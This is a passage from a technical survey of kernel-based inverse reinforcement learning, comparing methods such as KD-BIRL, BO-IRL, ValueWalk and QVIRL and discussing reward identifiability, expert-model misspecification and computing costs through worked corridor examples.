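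The natural baseline is therefore ordinary kernel regression on the same 5,000 or 10,000 examples, with predictions clipped to the limits, but the comparison omits it. The scores are good evidence that kernels can imitate a robot controller from little data. They are not evidence of transfer, because the learned objective covers a single decision and contains nothing about the robot's later goals. If the robot's legs became heavier, minimising the same objective would produce the same actions as before.

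## Kernels that compare whole reward functions

The kernels so far compare states, or states and actions, and determine what shape a single reward function can take. A kernel can also compare two whole reward functions, each given as a list of parameters. The learner can then use how well one candidate reward explains the expert's behaviour to predict how well a similar candidate would. This kind of kernel guides the search among candidates but doesn't make the reward itself more flexible. The reward can be a lookup table or a linear function.

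These predictions are useful because properly testing a candidate reward function usually requires solving its forward problem, which Bayesian IRL may have to do thousands of times.

### The cost of sampling rewards

Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk changes the reward only slightly at each step, so a million steps yield far fewer than a million independent samples. The table shows the seconds needed per effective sample, which is equivalent to one independent draw. The figures come from *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the ValueWalk sampler.

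| Sampler | Grid of 9 cells | Grid of 36 cells | Grid of 144 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with gradients | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

At these rates, 1,000 effective samples on the largest grid take PolicyWalk almost three days and ValueWalk 13 minutes. Using gradients to propose better rewards helps, but most of the remaining gap comes from avoiding the forward problem. ValueWalk proposes Q-values and computes the reward from them with the Bellman equation, the shortcut that QVIRL later adopted. ValueWalk is still slow on continuous tasks such as balancing a pole or landing a simulated spacecraft, where it took between 2 and 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL, the method introduced in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021).

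Kernels between rewards can reduce planning in two other ways. A learner can solve the forward problem in advance for a fixed set of rewards and interpolate between them, or it can choose carefully which rewards to test.

### Estimating the likelihood from other agents

*Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) takes the first approach. Its method, KD-BIRL, needs a training set of behaviour by agents with known reward functions. If no such data exist, the researcher picks some reward functions, solves the forward problem for each and records what the agents do. Each training entry (sⱼ, aⱼ, Rⱼ) contains a state, an action and the agent's reward function.

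The learner wants the probability of seeing the expert in state s taking action a if its reward were R. This is a conditional density, which equals the joint density of (s, a, R) divided by the density of R. KD-BIRL estimates both by placing a Gaussian bump on every training entry. Their ratio is

p̂(s, a | R) = Σⱼ wⱼ(R) k((s, a), (sⱼ, aⱼ)), where wⱼ(R) = k′(R, Rⱼ) / Σₗ k′(R, Rₗ).

Here k compares state-action pairs and k′ compares reward functions. The predicted behaviour under R is a weighted average of the training agents' behaviour, with most weight on the agents whose reward functions are closest to R.

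Multiplying the prior by p̂ for every observed state-action pair gives the posterior, up to a constant. Mandyam and colleagues sample rewards from it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the posterior's gradient to propose distant but plausible rewards. The sampling requires no planning. The estimate covers states as well as actions, so the training agents should act in the expert's environment and start from similar states.

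Mandyam and colleagues also argue, in one version of the paper, that the usual likelihood based on Q-values may not produce rational Bayesian updates. They construct a case where the less likely of two observations has the higher posterior probability. This is a reasonable concern for unnormalised exponentiated Q-values. But ValueWalk and QVIRL divide by the sum over all available actions, which gives each action an ordinary probability, so Bayes' rule applies. The reduction in computation is the stronger reason to use KD-BIRL.

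The interpolation can go wrong because Euclidean distance between reward tables does not reflect which cells are neighbours. Suppose the corridor has three training agents, with a reward of 1 in cell 1, cell 3 and cell 5 respectively, and an equal number of samples from each. A candidate reward of 1 in cell 4 is at Euclidean distance √2 from each training reward, so each agent gets a weight of one third whatever the kernel's width. KD-BIRL therefore predicts an even mixture of staying in cell 1, walking to cell 3 and walking to cell 5, whereas the real agent would walk to cell 4 and stay there.

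### What the consistency result assumes

Mandyam and colleagues prove that with unlimited training data and demonstrations, the posterior concentrates on rewards that produce the same distribution of states and actions as the true one. The proof requires that the space of possible rewards be bounded, that the training rewards cover all of it, and that the prior not rule out rewards close to the true one. The kernel widths must also shrink as the training set grows, but slowly enough that each estimate still averages over many entries. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it can't be used to estimate how much data a given accuracy requires.

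It also requires the true density to be a smooth function of the reward, which conflicts with using optimal agents for training. Suppose the reward in the corridor is 1 in cell 3 and x in cell 5. An optimal agent in cell 3 stays if x is 1.11 and moves on if x is 1.12, so its behaviour changes abruptly. The condition is more natural for agents whose choices change gradually with the reward, as in the soft Bellman model.

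### Too few training rewards

Density estimation gets harder as the number of parameters grows. Covering ten values of one parameter takes ten training rewards, but covering every combination of ten values for each of the 25 cells in a 5 by 5 grid would take 10²⁵.

With a small training set, there is a more specific problem. For a Gaussian kernel, the weights depend on the squared distance

‖R − Rⱼ‖² = ‖R‖² − 2R·Rⱼ + ‖Rⱼ‖².

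The term ‖R‖² is the same for every training reward, so it cancels when the weights are normalised. The normalised weights therefore depend on R only through its inner products with the differences between training rewards. Two training rewards have one such difference, so the likelihood can vary along only one direction in the space of rewards. With n training rewards, it can vary along at most n − 1 directions, and only the prior distinguishes between rewards that differ solely in the remaining directions.

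This makes the first experiment hard to interpret. On a 2 by 2 grid, the expert's reward was (0, 0, 0, 1), and the training agents had the rewards (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). By the formula above, the likelihood depends only on the first cell's reward minus the second's, so the posterior for the fourth cell should stay at the uniform prior. But Mandyam and colleagues report that KD-BIRL's samples were more concentrated around the true reward than those of Ramachandran and Amir's method or AVRIL. The published formula can't produce that result from those two training rewards, so the program or the data probably differed from the description.

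Concentration around the true reward isn't necessarily a good sign either. A reward of (0, 0, 0, 0.5) produces the same optimal policy as (0, 0, 0, 1), so an optimal expert's demonstrations can't distinguish them. With a uniform prior, an accurate posterior would be spread over both.

On a 5 by 5 grid with three training rewards, the posterior mean was highest in the correct corner but wrong in some other cells. Mandyam and colleagues conclude that the density estimate works poorly with 25 separate parameters. With only three training rewards, the likelihood can vary in at most two directions, which would be enough to explain the errors.

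To avoid comparing full reward tables, KD-BIRL can treat the reward as a weighted sum of a few known features and compare the weights. On a 10 by 10 grid, using the agent's two coordinates as features reduced the number of parameters from 100 to 2. KD-BIRL recovered the signs and relative sizes of the weights in two tests. In one of them, however, the prior was centred on (0.5, 0.5), which already has the same signs and ratio as the true weights, (1, 1).

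The remedy also brings back the limitations of a linear reward, however accurate the estimated likelihood is.

### Simulated sepsis treatment

The most demanding test of KD-BIRL used a simulator of patients with sepsis, in which an agent chooses combinations of drugs and other treatments. Mandyam and colleagues trained a neural network to compress a state, which consists of 46 measurements, and a treatment into three features. They then generated artificial rewards as weighted sums of those features. KD-BIRL received demonstrations from four training rewards, which can be enough to learn the three weights because four rewards can differ from one another in three independent directions.

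The experiments used four true rewards. With fewer than 1,000 expert samples, KD-BIRL had a lower expected value difference than AVRIL. When AVRIL had a prior based on the mean and variance of the training rewards, KD-BIRL did as well or better, and its results varied less.

The comparison supports using related data when it exists, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of the kernel. AVRIL's prior summarised the training rewards in two numbers and contained nothing about how the training agents behaved. The researchers also evaluated AVRIL by running its own policy, but evaluated KD-BIRL by training new agents on its sampled rewards. The true rewards were built from the same three features that KD-BIRL used, so the test couldn't show whether the compression discards something a doctor would care about. Bajgar and colleagues consider the method suitable only for very small problems.

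### Choosing which rewards to test

*Efficient Exploration of Reward Functions in Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bayesian Optimization* (Balakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) still solves the forward problem, but tries to do so for as few rewards as possible. Bayesian optimisation is a method for minimising a function that is slow to evaluate. It fits a Gaussian process to the values computed so far, then evaluates the point with the largest expected improvement on the lowest value found. That point usually has a low predicted value, a very uncertain one, or both.

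BO-IRL uses a Gaussian process to model the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations as a function of the reward's parameters. The negative log-likelihood measures how badly each reward fits the demonstrations. GPIRL instead places a Gaussian process on the reward at each state.

An ordinary Gaussian kernel on the parameters works poorly because very different parameters can produce identical behaviour. Suppose a corridor reward has two parameters, an amount h in cell 3 and a constant c added to every cell. Rewards A and B both have h = 1, but c is 0 in A and 5 in B. The constant doesn't affect behaviour, so the two rewards have the same likelihood, but a kernel with length scale 1 gives them a similarity of only exp(−12.5), or about 0.000004. Testing A therefore barely reduces the learner's uncertainty about B, and the learner may solve another forward problem to compute a likelihood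 it already has. The same is true of every other value of c far enough from those already tested.

Balakrishnan and colleagues therefore compare rewards by how they rank a fixed set of trajectories. The procedure is as follows.

1. Take an expert trajectory τ.
2. Generate several random trajectories with the same starting state and length.
3. For a candidate reward, add up the discounted reward R(τ) along the expert's trajectory and R(τ′) along each random one.
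4. Compute ρ = exp R(τ) / (exp R(τ) + Σ exp R(τ′)).
5. Repeat this for several expert trajectories and apply a Gaussian kernel to the resulting list of numbers.

Computing ρ requires no planning, because the constant Z that normalises the maximum entropy model appears in every term and cancels. The learner solves a forward problem only when it tests a reward.

In the corridor example, the expert walks 1-2-3-3-3, and the random trajectories are 1-1-1-1-1 and 1-2-3-4-5. The table adds a reward C, with h = −1 and c = 0, which makes cell 3 the worst.

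| Reward | Cell 3 | Other cells | Gaussian similarity to A | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 0.000004 | 0.73 |
| C | −1 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Under the ordinary kernel, A is more similar to C than to B, even though C drives the agent away from cell 3. The projection maps A and B to the same point and C to a distant one.

The projection also handles reward shaping, which adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′ and leaves the best policy unchanged. Along a trajectory of length L, these additions cancel except for −φ(s₀) at the start and γᴸφ(s_L) at the end. The first term cancels in ρ because the trajectories share a starting state, and the second approaches zero as trajectories get longer.

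Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that any two rewards with the same policy map to the same point if the maximum entropy model holds. "Policy" here has to mean that model's random policy, because multiplying A by five leaves the optimal policy unchanged but raises ρ from 0.73 to 0.999. ρ should change, since an expert with the larger reward would make fewer mistakes and the likelihood would differ.

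The opposite error can do more damage. If both random trajectories had stayed in cells 1 and 2, adding a huge reward in cell 5 would not have changed ρ, even though it would draw the agent away from cell 3. The kernel would wrongly predict the same likelihood with or without that reward. More random trajectories reduce this risk, but a random walk rarely reaches distant states.

### How many forward problems it saved

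Balakrishnan and colleagues tested BO-IRL on a 6 by 6 grid with coins, a 20,199-state model of the road network in Börlange, Sweden, and a maze with continuous positions. The table shows the share of runs that reached the expert's average return and the mean number of iterations this took. Each method in the table solves a forward problem at every iteration.

| | Grid | Road network | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
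| BO-IRL, projected kernel | 70%, 16.0 | 100%, 2.0 | 80%, 51.4 |
| BO-IRL, Gaussian kernel | 50%, 30.0 | 80%, 9.5 | 20%, 28.0 |
| BO-IRL, Matérn kernel | 60%, 22.2 | 100%, 5.6 | 20%, 56 |
| Ramachandran and Amir's method | 80%, 630.5 | 80%, 98 | not applicable |

BO-IRL solved about 614 fewer forward problems than Ramachandran and Amir's method on the grid and 96 fewer on the road network. Most of the saving comes from Bayesian optimisation itself, since it also needed far fewer than the older method when used with a Gaussian kernel. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, which is meant to map the whole posterior and doesn't stop at the first good reward. The older method also succeeded slightly more often on the grid.

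The projection reduced the number of forward problems by another 14 on the grid and 7.5 on the road network. The grid result is noisy, with standard deviations of 15.6 for the projected kernel and 34.4 for the Gaussian. The advantage is clearest in the maze, with 80% success against 20%. However, Balakrishnan and colleagues write in an appendix that the Matérn kernel did better there, which contradicts their table.

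They also ran adversarial IRL, a neural method that improves its policy and reward together. It took 70 to 90 iterations, though each needs much less computation because it doesn't solve a full forward problem.

Each of these rewards had only two or three unknown parameters. Balakrishnan and colleagues leave larger reward spaces to future work, so BO-IRL has not yet been shown to search over rewards as flexible as those GPIRL learns.

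### What several rewards offer that one does not

In a fourth test, a robot arm had to reach a target. The reward had two unknown parameters: the distance within which the arm counted as having arrived, and the penalty for being outside it. After 11 iterations, BO-IRL had found a reward with a small distance, which captures the task well. By iteration 90, it had found a reward with a higher likelihood but a much larger distance, so the arm could stop well short of the target, and success rates fell. A method that returned only the most likely reward would have returned the worse one. With both available, someone who knows the purpose of the task can pick the better one.

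A posterior can also show how the rewards of different states depend on each other. ValueWalk's 3 by 3 grid had an obstacle worth −30 and a goal worth 10, where the episode ended. Some sampled reward functions gave the goal a mildly negative reward, but only when other cells had negative rewards too. This is possible because the expert might have gone to the goal either for its reward or to end the episode and escape penalties elsewhere. Neither a single estimate nor a separate error bar for each cell would show this dependence.

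*Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a Bayesian model to infer what attackers want but computes only the most probable reward, not the full posterior distribution over rewards.

Planning for uncertainty has also brought little measurable benefit so far, even with an accurate posterior. On Bajgar and colleagues' random grids, ValueWalk's average return over the worst 10% of plausible rewards was 59.9 (standard error 2.8) without planning for those cases and 62.1 (standard error 2.3) with it.

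### Whether the uncertainty is accurate

Mandyam and colleagues plot KD-BIRL's posteriors and measure the value lost by acting on sampled rewards, but they don't check how often its intervals contain the true reward. That check matters because an interpolated likelihood can produce a posterior tightly concentrated around the wrong reward.

BO-IRL's Gaussian process represents uncertainty about the likelihood of each reward, rather than about which reward is correct. Uncertainty about the likelihoods disappears as the learner tests more candidates. But even when the learner knows the likelihoods of two rewards precisely, both can be equally high, in which case the demonstrations don't distinguish the rewards. Balakrishnan and colleagues don't combine the likelihoods with a prior, as they would need to for a posterior over rewards.

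Bajgar and colleagues provide the most direct check of calibration. On their 100 grids, 90% intervals contained the true reward in 88.8% of states for ValueWalk and 90.1% for QVIRL. For the probabilities of the expert's actions, coverage was 91.0% for ValueWalk, 91.3% for QVIRL and 72.7% for AVRIL. AVRIL's intervals are too narrow because it ties the reward to a single estimate of the Q-values.

The simulated expert followed the model of behaviour that all three methods assume, so these grids test whether a method approximates the correct posterior when its assumptions hold. A human expert may not follow that model, and an exact posterior under the wrong model can still put high probability on the wrong reward functions.

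QVIRL also learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels, which Bajgar and colleagues describe as a first for Bayesian IRL. Its average score was 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, compared with 20.0 and 740 for a strong method that learns a single estimate. It gave much higher probability to expert actions it had not seen in training. The calibration of its rewards remains untested at this scale because no accurate sampler was available for comparison.

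## What the data, the expert model and the kernel must supply

A learner with real demonstrations has to rely on assumptions about the expert, the environment and the shape of the reward. If one of these assumptions is wrong, more data usually doesn't correct the result. Even if they all hold, different rewards can still produce identical behaviour.

### Rewards that behaviour cannot separate

Reward shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′, where the potential Φ can be any function of the state. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this preserves the optimal policies in every MDP.

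A noisy expert reveals more than an optimal one, because its action probabilities show how much better one action is than another. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much. Suppose the expert follows the soft Bellman model, and the learner knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor, the noise level and the expert's whole policy π. With the noise level set to 1, the rewards that produce π are

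R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where v can be any function of the state. Each choice of v gives a different reward, and v is then the soft value function for that reward. The corridor has five cells and three actions, so a reward has 15 entries. The policy supplies ten independent numbers, because the probabilities in each cell sum to 1. That leaves five free values, one per cell. Changing v has the same effect as shaping, averaged over the possible next states.

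In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) let the reward depend on the next state as well. Two rewards then have the same soft policy if and only if they differ by shaping and by changes that preserve each action's average reward. The same holds for Ramachandran and Amir's model. More rewards are consistent with an optimal expert, since its policy shows only which actions are best.

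The ambiguity left by a noisy expert is harmless if the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned, because all the candidate rewards rank every policy in the same order there. The ambiguity can cause problems when the reward is transferred to another environment.

### A wall in the corridor

The corridor's true reward is 1 in cell 3 and 0 elsewhere. If it is shaped with the potential 2x, where x is the cell number, moving right from cell 4 immediately earns 0.9 × 10 − 8 = 1, and moving left earns 0.9 × 6 − 8 = −2.6. Staying in cell 3 earns 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 6 = 0.4 per step, or a discounted total of 4. Going from cell 4 to cell 3 and staying there is still the best option, with a total value of −2.6 + 0.9 × 4 = 1.

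Suppose a learner has found this reward and stored it by state and action, so its table has an entry of 1 for moving right in cell 4. Someone then builds a wall between cells 4 and 5. Pushing against the wall leaves the agent in cell 4, but the table still assigns a reward of 1 to every push. Under the stored reward, pushing forever is worth 10 and going to cell 3 is worth 1, whereas under the true reward they are worth 0 and 9.

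Even an agent that starts in cell 1 now walks straight through cell 3 and ends up against the wall. It earns a true reward of 0.81 instead of 8.1.

The shaping formula itself would have avoided this. For a push that fails, it gives 0.9 × 8 − 8 = −0.8, so the agent would go to cell 3. But no move to the right from cell 4 failed in the original corridor, so the demonstrations don't determine the reward for such a failure. Skalse and colleagues prove this more generally for rewards that depend on the next state. Wherever the new dynamics differ from the old ones, some equivalent reward gives the affected actions any chosen average reward.

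Changing the discount factor can also make the stored reward lead to the wrong behavior, even without a wall. If an agent plans with the stored reward and a discount factor of 0.5, it leaves cell 3 and walks to cell 5, although staying in cell 3 is still best under the true reward.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measure how differently two rewards rank policies. They show that after any change to the dynamics, however small, the set of equivalent rewards contains some that are as far apart as their scale allows. The same holds for changes to the discount factor, unless actions don't affect what happens next. This happens because equivalent rewards can differ by potentials of any size, so even a tiny change can produce a large error when multiplied by a large potential.

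### When a policy does determine the reward

Levine and colleagues write in their GPIRL paper that a complete stochastic policy uniquely determines the reward. This is nearly right for their rewards, which depend only on the state. It is false when each state and action has its own reward, as the five free values show.

The corridor shows why. If the reward is the same for every action in a cell, it cancels when we compare two actions, and the soft Bellman equations give

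log π(right | s) − log π(stay | s) = γ( V(s + 1) − V(s) ).

The policy therefore determines the difference in value between each pair of neighbouring cells, so fixing the value of cell 1 fixes the other four. The reward is then R(s) = log π(stay | s) + (1 − γ)V(s). The value of cell 1 is the only free choice, and changing it adds a constant to the reward.

Cao and colleagues show that in a deterministic environment, a state-only reward is identified up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either of them in one step from some common state, or if a chain of such links connects them. With random transitions, the same condition works if each state has enough actions with sufficiently different effects. Levine and colleagues' object worlds appear to qualify, which may help explain why GPIRL's rewards transferred well.

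The condition can fail in simple environments. One example is a ring of six cells, numbered in order, where the agent must move one cell clockwise or anticlockwise at each step. Every step moves the agent between an even cell and an odd one, so even and odd cells are never linked. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to the reward of every even cell and subtracting 0.9 from the reward of every odd cell does not change the expert's behaviour.

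Assuming a state-only reward also rules out the shaped reward that failed at the wall, which gave different amounts for moving left and right from the same cell. An expert who dislikes moving violates this assumption, but a learner can test it. In the corridor, the log ratio of the probability of moving right to that of staying, measured in cell 3, should be exactly minus the log ratio for moving left versus staying in cell 4. If each move carries a penalty, both log ratios fall and no longer sum to zero.

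If the reward does depend on actions, the learner needs demonstrations from more than one setting. Cao and colleagues prove that demonstrations from two agents with the same reward identify it up to a constant if the agents' discount factors or environments differ in the right way. In the corridor, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5 are enough. Watching the expert with and without the wall is not enough, because it reveals only the difference between the free values of cells 4 and 5. Four of the five free values remain, and a wall somewhere else could expose another bad reward.

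Even when two settings suffice in theory, they may be too similar in practice. The learner recovers the reward by solving a system of linear equations, and when the settings are too similar, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the multiple-expert result also covers other kinds of smoothly random expert. It doesn't extend to experts who always take the best action, or who do so apart from occasional random moves, because their choices don't show how much better the best action is.

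### What a small norm selects

A penalty on the kernel norm selects among equivalent rewards. With enough demonstrations and a weak penalty, the learner returns the one with the smallest norm, which may not be the expert's reward.

In the corridor, a kernel narrow enough to treat all 15 state-action pairs as unrelated makes the squared norm equal to the sum of the squared rewards. The table compares three reward functions that produce the same soft policy in the original corridor. The last two columns give totals for an agent in cell 4 after the wall goes up.

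| Reward | Norm | Left, stay and right in cell 4 | Pushing against the wall | Going to cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1.73 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Shaped with 2x | 5.90 | −2.6, −0.8, 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Smallest norm | 1.12 | 0.32, −0.19, −0.22 | −2.2 | 7.1 |

The penalty avoids the reward that failed and selects one that sends the agent the right way. It also rules out the very large potentials behind the worst cases in Skalse and Abate's theorems. But the selected reward still differs from the true one, because it gives 0.32 for stepping towards cell 3 from either side. If a wall sealed off cell 3, an agent in a neighbouring cell would push against the wall forever. That is harmless here only because no other cell has any true reward.

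Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) also select a single reward, but without a kernel norm. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, they first estimate the expert's policy and then use least squares to pick one reward from the set that Cao and colleagues describe. Because this choice is unique, they can prove how quickly the estimate approaches it as the data grow. They call it a representative of the compatible rewards and say that it does not remove the underlying ambiguity. The same is true of a reward selected by a kernel norm.

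### How the expert really behaves

All of these results assume that the expert follows the learner's model. Real people don't, so it matters how far they can depart from it before the learned reward goes wrong. Skalse and Abate work this out for three common models, using two standards. The weaker standard requires only that the learned reward have the right optimal policies, while the stronger one requires that it rank all policies correctly.

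Assuming a perfectly optimal expert allows no departure from optimal behavior under either standard. This is a problem for the rewards that KPIRL returns, though its mixture of policies still earns about as much as the expert.

Ramachandran and Amir's model tolerates much more error under the weaker standard. The expert can make any pattern of mistakes, as long as it tries every action sometimes and takes the best actions most often. Under the stronger standard, the only permissible error is in the noise level, and that error only rescales the reward.

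Under the stronger standard, the maximum causal entropy model, which GPIRL and Anahtarci and colleagues use, also tolerates a wrong noise level but no other error. It has no equally simple guarantee under the weaker standard, because its soft value function adds a bonus for having a choice of actions, so the best action isn't always the most likely.

Suppose a person chooses between two rooms and remains in the chosen one. The small room offers one action, and the large room offers three actions with identical effects. The person thinks the large room is slightly better and enters it 60% of the time. With γ = 0.9, the model adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the value of each step in the large room. It therefore predicts that people will almost always choose the large room if the rewards are equal. To fit the observed 60%, the learner must assign the small room 1.05 more reward per step. An agent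 that maximised this reward would choose the small room, an error caused entirely by how the designer listed the actions.

Other departures are systematic features of human behaviour. Skalse and Abate cite evidence that people discount the future hyperbolically, not exponentially, and that they are sensitive to risk. Even if the expert discounts exponentially, assuming the wrong discount factor causes errors. Suppose only cells 1 and 5 have positive rewards, and an expert in cell 1 stays there. If the expert is optimal and has discount factor γ, the ratio of cell 1's reward to cell 5's must be at least γ³. With a discount factor of 0.4, the ratio could be as low as 0.064, but a learner that assumes 0.9 infers that it is at least 0.729.

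A kernel makes errors in the expert model harder to notice. A linear reward may fit biased behaviour poorly, which at least lets the designer see that something is wrong, but a flexible reward can often fit it perfectly by representing the bias as a preference.

Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues (2021) found large errors in the inferred reward when the model of the expert was wrong, and smaller errors as the model became more realistic. Learning the expert's biases and reward together is much harder, because an expert who maximises R behaves identically to one who minimises −R. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a general preference for simple explanations does not rule out degenerate solutions of this type.

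Small estimation errors can matter too. A soft expert acts almost at random whether the reward in cell 3 is +0.001 or −0.001, so the two resulting policies are nearly indistinguishable, yet the two rewards rank policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate prove that every expert model whose policy changes continuously with the reward has this weakness. They note that their proof concerns rewards very close to zero, which may be rare, and suggest setting a minimum size for rewards. A penalty on the norm doesn't enforce such a minimum, since it favours small rewards.

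### Known, sampled and ignored dynamics

GPIRL and the kernel version of maximum causal entropy IRL need the transition probabilities. If these are wrong, the learner can infer a preference from something the expert had to do.

Suppose cell 4 has a reward of 0.2 and cell 5 has a reward of 1, but a wall separates them and the learner's model omits it. The expert reaches cell 4 and stays. In the learner's model, the expert could have moved to cell 5, so the learner wrongly infers that cell 4's reward is at least as high. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three expert models is guaranteed to be robust to even a slight error in the dynamics. Their proof again uses rewards that depend on the next state, so it doesn't directly cover a kernel on states alone, but the wall example shows that wrong dynamics can also distort a state-only reward.

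Sampling is a reasonable alternative when nobody can write down the transition probabilities. KPIRL can run policies in a simulator, as it did for the web game, but the simulator has to be accurate. A learner can also estimate the probabilities by counting what follows each action. Cao and colleagues note that these estimates converge if every state-action pair keeps appearing in the data. A noisy expert will eventually try every action in every state if it can always get from any state to any other, but this may take a long time.

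Belomestny and colleagues also analyse a version in which the learner has only trajectories. This version approximates the effect of the dynamics with a limited set of basis functions, and refines the result iteratively using observed transitions. Their error bound has separate terms for the policy estimate, the limited set of basis functions and the iterative updates.

KDMRL ignores the dynamics during learning, but in exchange it has to assume that the expert spends most of its time in rewarding situations.

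### What the kernel assumes

Anahtarci and colleagues assume that the true reward lies in the RKHS, and KPIRL's guarantee also needs a limit on its norm. Neither result requires an exact match to be useful. Suppose some function in the RKHS is within e of the true reward in every state. The discounted visits of two policies differ by at most 2/(1 − γ) in total, so

|V(π) − V(π′)| ≤ B × (kernel distance) + 2e/(1 − γ),

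where B is the norm of the approximating function. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.05 in every state adds at most 1 to the possible loss. A closer approximation reduces e but may increase B, as it does when a smooth kernel has to reproduce a sharp edge.

Choosing the wrong inputs is a more serious mistake, because no choice of weights can fix it. Suppose a lamp hangs in cell 3 and the expert goes there for the light. With a kernel on the cell number, the learner assigns a high reward to cell 3, which fits every demonstration. If someone moves the lamp to cell 5, the learned reward still sends the agent to cell 3. Adding brightness as an input lets the learner represent the right reward, but brightness and position explain the behaviour equally well in the original corridor, so the learner also needs demonstrations with the lamp in different places.

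The length scale has to suit the spacing of the data as well as the shape of the reward. Suppose the learner has inferred a reward of 1 in two cells that are six steps apart and knows nothing about the cells between them. With a Gaussian kernel, the smallest-norm reward function that fits both values is 0.02 at the midpoint if the length scale is 1, and 1.07 if it is 3. The shorter scale produces a drop in reward between the cells that the expert's behaviour doesn't support. Learning the scale from demonstrations, as GPIRL does, helps only if the demonstrations vary enough to reveal it.

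### Far from any demonstration

Better experts tend to cover fewer states in their demonstrations, because they stray from the best path less often. Skalse and colleagues show that unlimited trajectories from a noisy expert reveal its policy in every state it can reach. Demonstrations from an optimal expert show only that the rewards of unvisited states are too low to make leaving its path better. In the corridor, where the expert walks to cell 3 and stays, cell 5 could have any reward up to 1.11, including an enormous penalty.

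Where there are no demonstrations, the kernel determines the reward, which returns to zero far from all the centres or inducing points. The demonstrations can't determine whether zero is good or bad, because they identify the reward at best up to a constant.

In the five-cell corridor, subtracting 1 from the true reward everywhere gives cell 3 a reward of 0 and the other cells −1. The true reward and the lowered one explain the demonstrations equally well. With a Gaussian kernel of length scale 1, their norms are 2.05 and 2.26, so a penalty on the norm barely distinguishes them.

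If the corridor is extended to 20 cells and an agent starts in cell 15, the original reward leads it to cell 3. Under the lowered reward, it walks to cell 7 and stays there, because the kernel extrapolates a reward of 0.01 for that cell, which is higher than the reward of any cell in the demonstrations. Subtracting a constant was harmless until the kernel had to estimate rewards for cells that the demonstrations didn't cover.

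A designer can reduce this risk through the choice of prior mean. If unfamiliar situations are probably dangerous, the mean should be lower than the rewards of familiar ones. Levine and colleagues note that the inducing points must cover the feature space well enough to represent an unknown reward. However, adding points does not reduce the risk by itself, because a point in a region without demonstrations makes the model more flexible but adds no evidence about the reward there.

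### Assumptions by method

The table lists what each method needs to return a useful reward or, for KPIRL and the kernel version of maximum causal entropy IRL, what it needs for its guarantee to hold. BO-IRL's kernel compares whole reward functions, so the method assumes a smooth likelihood rather than a smooth reward.

| Method | Expert model | Dynamics | What the kernel must fit | What the data must cover |
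|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPIRL | Optimal | Model or simulator | State reward in the RKHS, with norm at most 1 | Expert's discounted visits |
| GPIRL | Noisily rational (causal entropy) | Known | State reward that varies smoothly with the weighted or warped features | Feature values that matter in the new environment |
| Levine and Koltun | Near a local optimum | Known and deterministic | Smooth reward with differentiable features | Paths that reveal the local trade-offs |
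| Maximum causal entropy with a kernel | In equilibrium with the population | Known | Reward for state, action and population in the RKHS | Expert's embedding and the population's distribution |
| KDMRL | Often in rewarding situations | Ignored during learning | Smooth density and reward | Long-run behaviour, not just the approach to a goal |
| Li and Burdick | Noisily rational | Known where the expert acted | Reward plus future value | States whose future value matters |
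| Control Lyapunov method | Follows a fixed control law to one target | Known exactly | Value function in the RKHS | Routes to the target |
| KD-BIRL | Like training agents with similar rewards | Same as for the training agents | Behaviour that changes smoothly with the reward | Training rewards that span the possible rewards |
| BO-IRL | Noisily rational (maximum entropy) | Model or simulator | Likelihood that changes smoothly with the projected reward | Random trajectories that reach the states that matter |

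## Accuracy and computing cost compared

Learning a reward requires collecting demonstrations, solving forward problems, and computing the reward function itself, which for kernel methods means arithmetic with the kernel matrix. A method that needs little work for one of these may need a lot for another.

### Three separate costs

For methods that match the expert's visits, a short calculation limits the number of demonstrations needed. Suppose k(s, s) = 1, as with the Gaussian kernel. The embedding of one trajectory then has norm at most 1/(1 − γ), so the average over M independent trajectories has an expected squared error of at most

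1 / ((1 − γ)²M).

With γ = 0.9, the typical error in kernel distance is at most 1 after 100 demonstrations and at most 0.1 after 10,000. These limits don't depend on the number of states or the number of features, which is infinite for the Gaussian kernel. The same limits apply to linear projection if every feature vector has length at most 1.

The loss in value can be as large as the kernel distance times the norm of the expert's reward. In the corridor, that norm is 2.05 at a length scale of 1 and 100 at a length scale of 3. At the longer scale, 100 demonstrations give no useful guarantee, because no policy can earn more than 10.

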